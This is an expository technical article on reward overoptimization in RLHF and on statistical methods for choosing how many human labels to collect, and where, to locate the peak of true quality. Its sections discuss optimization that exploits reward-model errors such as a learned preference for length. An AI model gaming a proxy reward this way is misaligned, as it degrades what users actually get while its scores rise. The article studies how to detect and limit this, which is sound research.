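# Adaptive and sequential designs for locating the peak of a reward overoptimization curve

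## The overoptimization curve and what a human label tells you

Reward overoptimization occurs when developers optimize an AI system so strongly against an imperfect measure of quality that the real quality of its outputs falls. It is a common problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a group of techniques for turning a language model, which on its own only continues text, into an assistant that gives useful answers. People cannot grade every response produced during this training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a second model to predict them, and use the predictions as grades. Optimizing for the predicted grade at first raises real quality too, but after a certain point real quality declines while the predicted grade keeps rising.

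Developers want to stop optimizing near that turning point. They need human judgments of the optimized system to find it, and those judgments are expensive and noisy. The number they need depends on the shape of the curve and on how much information each judgment provides.

### Optimizing against a reward model

A reward model predicts human judgments, and its score is the proxy reward. True reward is the quality that people care about, which developers measure by asking people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts. Hired raters read each post and picked the better of two summaries. The reward model learned to give each summary a score r, such that σ(r_A − r_B) predicts the chance that a rater picks summary A over summary B, where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a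 probability. Equal scores predict an even split, and if A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 73%.

Best-of-n sampling is one of two common ways developers raise the proxy reward. The model produces n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change. With n = 1 the result is the starting model, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

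In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted from its starting point. The size of this penalty controls the strength of optimization.

The overoptimization curve plots true reward against the amount of optimization. A setting is an amount of optimization that a developer could test, such as one value of n or one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training).

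### Measuring the distance from the starting model

The usual horizontal axis of the curve comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let Q(y) be the probability that the starting model produces response y, and P(y) the probability that the optimized model produces it. Then

KL = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses and the logarithm is the natural one. If the two models behave identically, KL is zero. It becomes large when the optimized model often produces responses that the starting model would almost never give. After reinforcement learning, developers estimate KL by sampling responses from the new model and averaging the difference between the two log-probabilities, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes. For best-of-n there is an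 exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the fraction of the starting model's responses that have a lower proxy reward than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), so selection makes a response n·u^(n−1) times as likely. The KL divergence from the starting model is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n responses. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This derivation assumes that no two responses tie. If the model often gives the same response word for word, the true divergence is smaller.

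KL grows slowly with n, from 1.2 at n = 8 to 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.2 at n = 512. It can get much larger in reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues reached a KL of 3.8 with a penalty coefficient of 0.10 and 19 with 0.05.

Researchers usually plot reward against the distance d, the square root of KL. For small changes to the policy, KL grows with the square of the size of the change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, caution against using d to compare methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. We can use d to order the settings of one method, but a best-of-n peak at d = 1.5 gives no reason to expect a reinforcement learning peak at the same place.

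### Why quality can rise and then fall

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen, only some of which produce a peak.

Suppose that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise. Choosing the response with the highest proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the expected gain in true reward is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy reward:

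Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) ).

With equal variances, every extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. Noise of this kind makes the curve shallower, but it cannot make true reward fall, however large n becomes.

The curve declines only if the reward model's errors get worse as optimization proceeds. A reward model learns from ordinary responses, and strong optimization produces responses unlike any in its training data. The standard example is length. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Stiennon and colleagues found such a bias. They had raters make small edits that improved a summary, then looked at the edits that also made it shorter. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it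 higher only 62.6% of the time. Mild selection on such a score still mostly finds better summaries, but as selection gets stronger, it increasingly finds summaries that are merely long.

Gao and colleagues expect failures outside the training data to explain most of the decline in their curves, but they did not test this interpretation separately. If the reward model is good enough, or the developer stops optimizing early enough, the curve will show only its rising part.

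Gao and colleagues also used a gold reward model in place of human raters to measure their curves, because they judged human labels too expensive. Differences between settings are small, so a reliable estimate of each one takes many judgments, and a curve requires estimates at many settings. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its score as the truth by definition. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure the gold score at every setting, at almost no cost and with no disagreement between raters. The resulting curves were smooth enough to fit with simple formulas.

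Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution has drawbacks. Two reward models may share mistakes that people would not make, so the results might not carry over to human raters. The setup also omits any gap between what raters choose and what people want. It leaves out the noise in human labels too, which is the most important omission for someone planning a study with human raters.

### A label as a yes-or-no answer

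A label is one human judgment of which of two responses is better. To measure a setting, a developer can show raters one response from the starting model and one from the optimized model, in random order, and record whether the optimized one wins. The fraction of wins is the win rate. At n = 1, the win rate is 50% on average because both responses come from the starting model.

Each label is a yes or a no, so it behaves like the toss of a biased coin. If the underlying win rate is p and the developer collects m labels, each on a new prompt, the standard error of the measured win rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/m. For win rates near 50% this is very close to

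0.5 / √m.

The exact numerator of the standard error is 0.48 at a win rate of 65%, so approximating it as 0.5 slightly overstates the error. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, so 100 labels measure the win rate to within about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin always takes four times as many labels, so 400 labels measure it to within about 5 points. A developer needs about 9,600 labels at that one setting to measure it to within one point.

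Having several people label the same pair reduces the noise from the rater, but not the noise from sampling the prompt and the two responses. A second label is therefore more useful on a new prompt when estimating a win rate.

### How often raters agree

Much of the noise in a label comes from people judging the same pair differently. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters carefully, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Even so, raters agreed with one another on only 72% of the pairs in the training data, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a test set. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% on the easiest.

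In papers from 2026, agreement between human raters ranges from 56% to 80%, depending on the task. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The researchers had kept only strong reports, which makes the choice harder. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, report 80% agreement on the helpfulness of responses and 60% on summaries, but they used two raters and only 50 pairs per task. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56% agreement on the persuasiveness of arguments, which is barely better than chance.

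*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a dataset of about 40,000 human comparisons, reports a weighted kappa of 0.89. This statistic corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit when two raters choose neighboring points on a graded scale, so the figure is not comparable to the percentages of agreement, even though it looks much higher.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%), and in 58.6% of cases where their original preference was slight. With so few cases, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%, but a better-chosen group of raters clearly would not remove all of the noise.

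In a simple model, disagreement between raters lowers the curve's peak but leaves it at the same setting. Suppose that each rater independently identifies the better response with probability q, the same for every pair. Two raters then agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², and every advantage over 50% shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1, which equals √(2a − 1). At 73% agreement, an advantage of 10 points appears in the labels as 6.8 points. At 60% agreement, it appears as 4.5 points, and detecting it takes about 2.3 times as many labels as at 73%. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so these numbers are only a guide.

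Shared biases are more serious, because they can move the peak. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better documents tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better ones was associated with length. They note that length and quality may be hard to separate in legal work. But if raters reward length for its own sake, as a reward model can, their labels will place the peak later than it really is, and collecting more labels will not correct this.

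### What a label costs

Lambert estimates that a human comparison in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while a judgment by a language model costs less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30 to $1.55, which they calculated by dividing the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by the number of samples it produced. Their estimate covers only labor, so it is best read as a lower bound for work that requires no special expertise.

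Expert labels cost more. The lawyers whom Yang and colleagues recruited took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, or $4 to $32 per label.

At $1.30 a label, measuring one setting to within a percentage point costs about $12,500. If lawyers do the labeling, it costs between $38,000 and $307,000. Measuring ten settings that precisely would cost ten times as much.

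### A running example

An invented best-of-n curve makes it possible to compare methods on equal terms. Let R(d) be the win rate over the starting model minus 50 points, written as a fraction:

R(d) = 0.2d − 0.0667d².

The numbers are made up, but the curve's shape is one that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n results. The win rates are what an unlimited number of raters would report, so they already include the effect of disagreement.

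| n | Distance d | Win rate | Share of the greatest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 61.7% | 78% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 64.3% | 96% |
| 25 | 1.50 | 65.0% | 100% |
| 68 | 1.80 | 64.4% | 96% |
| 256 | 2.13 | 62.3% | 82% |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 59.2% | 61% |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 50.0% | 0% |

The win rate climbs quickly to a peak of 65% at n of about 25, then declines so gradually that the gain disappears only at n of about 22,000. The curve is very flat near its peak. Any n from about 10 to 68 keeps at least 96% of the gain, and the win rates in that range differ by less than one percentage point.

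### Location, height and loss

A developer trying to "find the peak" may want any of three quantities. Peak location is the setting at which true reward is highest, here n of about 25. Peak height is the true reward at that setting, here a win rate of 65%. Loss is how much true reward the developer gives up by stopping at a different setting.

The peak's location is the hardest to estimate because the curve is flat near the top. Suppose a developer measures n = 10 and n = 25 with 9,600 labels each, and the true difference is 0.7 points. The 95% margin on the measured difference is about 1.4 points, so the developer still could not say with confidence which setting is better.

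The peak's height is easier to estimate than its location, since it takes only one well-measured setting near the top, but picking the best of several noisy measurements biases the estimate upward. Suppose a developer tries n = 10, 16, 25, 40 and 64 with 400 labels each and reports the best result. The true values at the five settings are nearly equal, and each measurement has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the highest of the five will on average be almost 3 points too high. Estimating the height from fresh labels at the chosen setting removes the bias.

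Loss is the easiest target to meet because a small error in the peak's location adds very little to it. In the running example, it equals 0.0667(d − 1.5)². A developer who stops at n = 10 loses 0.7 points but generates fewer than half as many responses per prompt as at n = 25, which may well be worthwhile. Stopping at n = 1,024 loses nearly 6 points, and a mistake of that size can be detected with far fewer labels. Loss is usually the quantity that matters to someone who just needs a good setting to deploy, but a researcher who wants to know how the peak moves as reward models improve needs its location.

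The best way to distribute the labels depends on the target. In a fixed design, the number of labels for each setting is chosen before any are collected. In an adaptive design, the labels collected so far determine where the next ones go. A batch design is an adaptive design in which the allocation changes only between groups of labels.

Commercial labeling favors batches. Lambert describes vendors delivering comparisons weekly under contracts that typically last six weeks. A developer on those terms could revise the plan about five times.

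## Fitting a law to the whole curve

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who measures settings there one at a time has to detect differences of less than a percentage point. This is unnecessary if the whole curve follows a law with two coefficients, because labels from any part of the curve help to estimate the coefficients, and the coefficients determine the peak. The developer can then collect labels where the curve is steep and calculate the location of the peak.

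Fitting a law to the whole curve can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In the running example, 19,200 labels were not enough to distinguish n = 10 from n = 25. If the curve follows a known formula and its height is roughly known, 400 labels at one well-chosen setting are enough to locate the peak between about n = 17 and n = 37.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning:

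R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gain in true reward over the starting model, so R(0) = 0. The coefficients α and β differ between proxy reward models. A larger α makes R rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start to decline sooner.

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. The slope of the best-of-n formula is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

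d* = α/(2β),

and its height is α²/(4β). In the running example, α = 0.2 and β = 0.0667, which gives a peak at d = 1.5 with a gain of 15 points. (One caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but this is the peak's location.) The slope of the reinforcement learning formula is α − β − β log d, so its peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1),

with height βd*.

The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which is a known flaw. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixed the slope but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), which has a third coefficient, γ. The best fits had small values of γ, for which this formula is nearly identical to the logarithmic one. With γ = 1 it becomes the best-of-n formula, so both laws belong to the same family.

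### How well the formulas predict

Many formulas can fit a smooth curve after the fact, so predicting new data is a harder test. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10, and the formula accurately predicted the new part of the curve.

The coefficients also change predictably with the size of the proxy reward model. Both best-of-n coefficients follow roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every reward model size, while β fell as the reward model grew. Since the peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1), a modest fall in β moves it a long way. For example, if α/β rises from 2 to 2.5, d* rises from 2.7 to 4.5. A developer who has fitted curves for several small reward models can therefore predict the peak for a larger one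 before collecting any labels for it. The size of the language model mattered much less. The peak came at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes Gao and colleagues tested.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 prompts. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. The formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

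However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. This is unsurprising because a win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 points, larger than most of the differences between the two formulas. The experiment therefore supports a smooth law with a single peak but does not show which one.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) provides more recent support, using a different formula. It predicted best-of-n curves for personalized writing tasks from measurements of each reward model's accuracy, plus one scale factor calibrated for each task. The average error was 2.9% across 15 combinations of task and reward model. The curves stop at n = 30, and the paper measured quality by word overlap with a reference text, so the results provide little evidence about the decline at large n.

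All of this work used a model or an automatic score in place of human raters, so it doesn't establish whether curves based on human ratings follow the same laws.

### A starting guess for the peak

The number of comparisons used to train the reward model gives a rough idea of where the peak will be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true reward a developer can gain with M training comparisons and a KL budget of K. They modeled the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proved that the gain is at most

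σ√( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget limits how selective the optimized model can be, and the comparisons limit how much anyone can know about which responses are good. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget of about log(pM), which suggests looking for the peak near d = √log(pM).

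The guess depends on p, which nobody knows in practice. With 100,000 comparisons, the formula gives d = 3.4 if p is 1 and d = 1.5 if p is 1 in 10,000.

The formula is more useful for updating a peak that a developer has already found. If the reward model in the running example is retrained on four times as many comparisons, the KL at the peak should rise by log 4, or about 1.4, which moves the peak from n = 25 to about n = 100. The increase in KL might be only half as large, because the best strategy that Aouad and colleagues could construct has √M where the upper bound has M. The peak would then be at about n = 50. Either value is a reasonable place to start searching.

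In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues tested the height of the peak but not its location. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxies on them. The highest gold reward each proxy reached grew in line with √log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two cases.

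Aouad and colleagues fitted the curve for each proxy to about a million gold scores, from a shared pool of 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The same number of human labels at $1.30 each would cost about $1.4 million. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Where the labels should go

A developer who trusts the best-of-n law can work out which settings are worth labeling. It helps to rewrite the law in terms of the peak's height H and location d*:

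R(d) = H[ 1 − (d/d* − 1)² ].

With x = d/d*, this becomes R = H·x(2 − x). A small change in H changes the gain by x(2 − x) times that change, and a small change in d* changes it by (2H/d*)·x(x − 1) times that change.

At the peak, x = 1 and the effect of d* is zero. Shifting the peak slightly leaves the win rate there almost unchanged, so labels at the peak provide information only about its height. At x = 2, the effect of H is zero because the law predicts a win rate of exactly 50% at 2d* whatever the peak's height. Labels there provide information only about the peak's location.

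The effect of location at 2d* is also strong: moving the peak by a small distance changes the win rate by 4H/d* times that distance. With m labels at 2d*, the standard error of the estimated location is therefore

0.5·d* / (4H√m).

In the running example, 400 labels at d = 3 give a standard error of 0.06. The 95% interval runs from 1.38 to 1.62, or from n = 17 to n = 37.

No other arrangement of m labels does better, provided that the largest setting the developer can test lies between 2d* and about 4.8d*. For small errors, any estimate of d* is a weighted sum of the labels. If w is the weight on a label at x, the weights must meet two conditions. An error in the height must cancel out, so

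Σ w·x(2 − x) = 0.

A shift in the location must come through in full, so

Σ w·x(x − 1) = d*/(2H).

Adding three quarters of the first equation to half of the second gives

Σ w·(x − x²/4) = d*/(4H).

The parabola x − x²/4 has its maximum of 1 at x = 2 and stays above −1 until x = 2 + 2√2 (about 4.83). Within that range, the absolute values of the weights must sum to at least d*/(4H). If every label is equally noisy, the standard error is at least the noise of one label times this sum, divided by √m. Putting all m labels at 2d* reaches this minimum.

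This is a special case of Gustav Elfving's 1952 method for finding the best design to estimate any one combination of a model's coefficients. *A note on optimal designs for estimating the slope* (2020) states the theorem for settings that run from zero to an upper limit, as they do here.

The upper limit of 4.8d* has no practical effect on best-of-n because reaching it would require an impossibly large n, but the lower limit often does have an effect. In the running example, 2d* means n = 22,000, so 400 labels on separate prompts would require 8.8 million responses, and generating them might cost more than the labels. If the developer can only reach n = 8,192, the best design uses two settings and needs about twice as many labels for the same precision. If the developer can only reach n = 430, or 1.5d*, the best design needs about 15 times as many.

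### Reaching the best design in steps

A developer has to know d* to put labels at 2d*, but needs the labels to estimate d*. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, call this the design dependence problem and review several remedies. An experimenter can design around a best guess, update the design as results arrive, or average over a range of plausible values.

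Relying on a guess at d* alone is risky, but updating the guess works well here because the developer can detect an error from the labels. Suppose the developer guesses that d* is 1.2 and tests d = 2.4, where n is about 860. If the guess were right, the win rate would be 50%. The measured win rate is 59.6%, so the peak must be later. If the developer also knows that the win rate peaks about 15 points above 50%, the law implies x(2 − x) = 9.6/15, which gives x = 1.6 on the falling side and d* = 2.4/1.6 = 1.5. The developer can then test the next batch at d = 3, twice the new estimate.

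Ford and Silvey (1980), in *A Sequentially Constructed Design for Estimating a Non-Linear Parametric Function*, solved a problem of this kind. They wanted to find the minimum of a curve θ₁x + θ₂x² from noisy measurements at settings between −1 and 1. Turned upside down, this is the best-of-n formula. Coad, a statistician at the University of Sussex, describes their procedure:

1. Take one measurement at −1 and one at +1.
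2. Add up all the results so far at each end.
3. Take the next measurement at the end whose total is closer to zero, and repeat from step 2.

This works because an error at one end affects the estimated minimum in proportion to the height of the curve at the other end. The best division therefore takes more measurements where the curve is closer to zero, in exactly the proportion that makes the two totals equal in size. The procedure keeps correcting any imbalance between the two totals.

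The same calculation holds for any two settings under the best-of-n law. In a labeling project, each setting's total is its wins minus its losses, and the next label goes to the setting whose total is smaller in absolute value. With n = 10 and n = 1,024, where the gains are 14.3 and 9.1 points, about 61% of the labels end up at n = 1,024. If the larger setting is at 2d*, almost all the labels go there. Ford and Silvey proved that their design converges to the best one even in this extreme case, where the best design uses a single setting.

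A developer using commercial labeling would apply the rule to whole batches instead of single labels. In the doctoral thesis *Optimal static and sequential design*, Ford (1976) covers experiments that must be run in batches and stresses the value of prior information in such problems.

Kathryn Chaloner published a Bayesian treatment of estimating the turning point in 1989. A Bayesian design starts from a probability distribution over the unknown coefficients and chooses the settings that do best on average over it. Such a design suits a developer whose starting guess is vague, because it spreads the first batch over several settings. Fedorov and Müller (1997) used a reparametrization in *Another View on Optimal Design for Estimating the Point of Extremum*. Rewriting the law in terms of H and d* is also a reparametrization.

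### What changes with yes-or-no answers

The derivation above assumes that a win rate can take any value and always has the same noise. This is a good approximation for win rates between about 35% and 65%. At large d, the law itself fails. In the running example, it predicts a negative win rate beyond d = 4.6.

The standard solution is to apply the law to the log-odds of winning. If P is the probability that a rater picks the optimized response, then

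log( P/(1 − P) ) = d(a − bd),

which always gives a probability between 0 and 1. The peak is at a/(2b), and the win rate returns to 50% at twice that distance, as before. This version may also be closer to what Gao and colleagues fitted, because a difference in reward model scores is a difference in log-odds.

A model of this kind is a quadratic logistic regression. *A New Characterization of Elfving's Method for High Dimensional Computation* (Bartroff, 2011) shows how to compute the best design for its turning point, a problem that also arises in medicine when doctors look for the dose that helps the most patients. The main difference from the ordinary case is that the information in a label depends on the win rate, P. Each label counts in proportion to √(P(1 − P)), which is largest at 50% and shrinks as P approaches 0% or 100%. The best settings therefore depend on all of the coefficients,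 so the experimenter needs estimates of them first.

Bartroff's model also has a constant term, which lets the curve start anywhere. The overoptimization curve does not need one because the win rate at d = 0 is 50% by construction. Labels are then most informative at 2d*, where the win rate is 50% again, so the one-setting design is still the best. In the running example, it remains the best even if the testable range extends beyond 4.8d*.

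### A confidence interval for the peak

The estimated location of the peak is α/(2β), a ratio of two noisy coefficients. This estimate is unstable when β might be close to zero, that is, when the curve might hardly bend.

The simplest interval comes from the delta method, which approximates the ratio as a linear function of the coefficients. This interval is always finite and symmetric around the estimate. A better method, due to E. C. Fieller, tests every possible peak location. If the peak is at d₀, the slope of the curve there, α − 2βd₀, is zero. The developer calculates this slope from the estimated coefficients, divides it by its standard error, and keeps d₀ in the interval if the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

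*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) explains that the set of surviving locations is either an ordinary interval, everything except a limited range, or every possible value.

Suppose a developer collects 400 labels at n = 10 and 400 at n = 1,024, and the observed win rates equal the true ones. The delta method gives an interval for d* from 1.24 to 1.76, or from n = 12 to n = 59. Fieller's method gives 1.32 to 2.03, or n = 14 to n = 166. Fieller's interval extends further to the right because a slightly straighter curve would peak much later. With only 100 labels at each setting, the delta method still gives a bounded interval, from 0.98 to 2.02. Fieller's set includes every location above 1.20, so the developer cannot yet rule out that quality keeps rising throughout.

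An unlimited interval is sometimes the correct answer. *Ratios* (2007) describes a theorem that any method unable to produce unlimited intervals for a ratio can fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) notes that Fieller's method has exactly the stated confidence level when the noise is normal, and cites a simulation study by economists in which Fieller's method did much better than the delta method.

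These intervals also assume that the developer fixed the number of labels at each setting in advance, but in an adaptive design such as Ford and Silvey's, the numbers depend on the results. A setting receives more labels afterward if early chance errors push its total toward zero than if they push it away, so errors toward zero average out sooner. Errors in the two directions therefore no longer balance, and the estimated coefficients do not follow the usual normal distribution.

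Statisticians have disagreed about how much the adaptive design matters. Ford and Silvey concluded from simulations that an experimenter can effectively ignore it. In 1985, Ford, Titterington and Wu proposed an exact interval, which Coad considers too wide. Wu also proposed a large-sample interval that year, which Coad thinks amounts to ignoring the adaptive design. Coad then derived a large-sample interval that accounts for it.

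According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), an interval that has to work for every possible adaptive rule must be wider than an ordinary one by a factor that grows with the number of coefficients and of observations. Ordinary intervals remain valid if the rule is stable, meaning that the division of observations among settings settles into a pattern that does not depend on chance. Ford and Silvey's rule is not stable when the larger setting is at 2d*. Wins and losses are then equally likely at that setting, so the difference between them wanders at random, and the number of labels the smaller setting receives depends on chance. The effect on the estimated location fades as labels accumulate, which fits Ford and Silvey's simulations, but only slowly.

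A developer who works in batches can compute a valid interval from the last batch alone if that batch covers at least two settings, because its plan is fixed once the earlier batches are complete. This interval ignores the earlier labels, so it makes the most sense when the last batch is large.

### When the developer picks the wrong law

The main objection to this approach is that its precision depends on having the right formula. The best design increases that dependence, because it puts all the labels far from the peak and relies on the formula for the rest of the curve.

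Gao and colleagues' two laws can place the peak differently given the same data. The reinforcement learning formula can also be written in terms of height and location, as R = H·x(1 − log x), where x = d/d*. Its gain returns to zero when log x = 1, which is at 2.72d*, compared with 2d* under the best-of-n law. If a developer finds a win rate of exactly 50% at d = 3, the peak is at 1.50 under the best-of-n law and at 1.10 under the reinforcement learning law. More labels at d = 3 would narrow the interval around the estimate from whichever law the developer assumed, but would not show which estimate is right.

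Choosing the wrong law reduces true reward only slightly. If the best-of-n law is correct and the developer stops at d = 1.10, or n of about 8, the loss is 1.0 percentage point. If the reinforcement learning law is correct and the developer stops at 1.50, the loss is 0.9 points. The mistake matters more in a study of the peak's location, because an error of this size could hide a real shift or create a false one.

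The curve might also follow neither law. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a different law for problems with checkable answers. Under this law, accuracy can keep improving as n grows if correct responses outnumber incorrect ones among those with the highest rewards. A developer who fitted a formula with a built-in peak to such a curve might report a peak that does not exist.

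The answer to these objections is to use some of the labels to test the law. Two settings are enough to estimate two coefficients, but the formula then fits perfectly whether or not it is right. Detecting a mismatch requires at least one more setting, which should be where the candidate laws disagree. The table compares the two laws' predicted win rates when both peak at 65% and return to 50% at d = 3.

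| n | Distance d | Best-of-n law (peak at 1.50) | Reinforcement learning law (peak at 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 57.5% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 61.7% | 64.4% |
| 25 | 1.50 | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| 430 | 2.25 | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The laws differ most at small n, where generating responses takes little compute. About 600 labels at n = 2 measure the win rate to within 4 points, just enough to separate the two predictions there. But Gao and colleagues warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, so we might learn little about the rest of the curve from a mismatch at n = 2. Labels at n = 430 avoid this problem, but the predictions differ by only 2.4 points there. Some labels near the peak are also necessary, because the comparison assumes that the peak's height is known.

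A developer can also fit the three-coefficient formula, d(α − βd^γ), and estimate γ from the labels. The gain then returns to zero at (1 + γ)^(1/γ) times d*. This factor is 2 when γ = 1, 2.25 when γ = 0.5, and approaches 2.72 as γ approaches zero. If the labels don't constrain γ, a return to 50% at d = 3 shows only that the peak is between d = 1.10 and d = 1.50, or between n of about 8 and 25.

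## Searching with nothing assumed but a single peak

A developer who trusts neither of Gao and colleagues' formulas can still assume that the curve has a single peak, as it does under both formulas and every formula between them. Comparing true reward at two values of n is then enough to narrow the search. If true reward is higher at n = 14 than at n = 4, the peak must lie above n = 4.

A search that drops the law and uses only comparisons can keep approaching the true peak as labels accumulate, even if no known formula fits the curve. It also avoids very large values of n, such as the 22,000 responses per prompt that the best design required in the running example. Many of its labels come from settings near the peak, so they measure the quality of systems that the developer might deploy.

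Assuming a single peak is weaker than assuming a law, but it can still be wrong. *Blackbox optimization of unimodal functions* reports that an image classifier's accuracy is roughly single-peaked in the learning rate (the size of each training step), but warns that its search methods may perform poorly on curves that are not single-peaked.

### Golden-section search without noise

Kiefer (1953), in *Sequential Minimax Search for a Maximum*, described a simple way to find the peak when measurements are exact:

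1. Measure the curve at 38.2% and 61.8% of the way along the range.
2. If the left setting is higher, discard everything to the right of the right setting. If the right setting is higher, discard everything to the left of the left one.
3. One of the two settings is still inside the remaining range. Measure one new setting and return to step 2.

The method is called golden-section search because the proportions come from the golden ratio. With these proportions, the measured setting that remains inside the new range is always 38.2% or 61.8% of the way along it, so each round after the first needs only one new measurement.

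The table applies the method to the running example, with distances from 0 to 2.13 (n = 1 to n = 256) and n rounded to whole numbers.

| Round | Settings compared | True win rates | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = 4 and n = 14 | 61.7% and 64.8% | n = 4 to 256 |
| 2 | n = 14 and n = 38 | 64.8% and 64.9% | n = 14 to 256 |
| 3 | n = 38 and n = 74 | 64.9% and 64.3% | n = 14 to 74 |
| 4 | n = 26 and n = 38 | 65.0% and 64.9% | n = 14 to 38 |

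With golden-section search, five measurements reduce the range of distances to 15% of its original length, and ten reduce it to about 1%. If the developer commits in advance to a large number of measurements, a related procedure based on Fibonacci numbers does slightly better. Kiefer calculated that golden-section search leaves a range about 1.17 times as long. However, the last measurement in the Fibonacci version must be as close as possible to the best earlier one, as Oliver and Wilde point out in *Symmetric Sequential Minimax Search for a Maximum*, and human raters could not tell two such settings apart.

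### The effect of one wrong comparison

Kiefer noted that nobody had yet found an optimal method for noisy measurements. Golden-section search is fragile under noise because it never returns to a range it has discarded.

Suppose the developer collects 400 labels at each setting. In the first round, the true win rates differ by 3.0 percentage points, and the standard error of the measured difference is 3.4 points, so the developer sees n = 4 ahead of n = 14 about 19% of the time. When that happens, the developer discards every setting above n = 14, including the peak, and the search ends at n = 14 even if every later comparison is correct.

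Later rounds are less reliable because the settings are closer together. In round 3, the settings differ by only 0.6 points, and a comparison with 400 labels at each setting favors the worse one about 43% of the time. After that error, the developer would keep only n = 38 to n = 256. The loss is small at the lower end of that range but reaches 2.7 points at the upper end.

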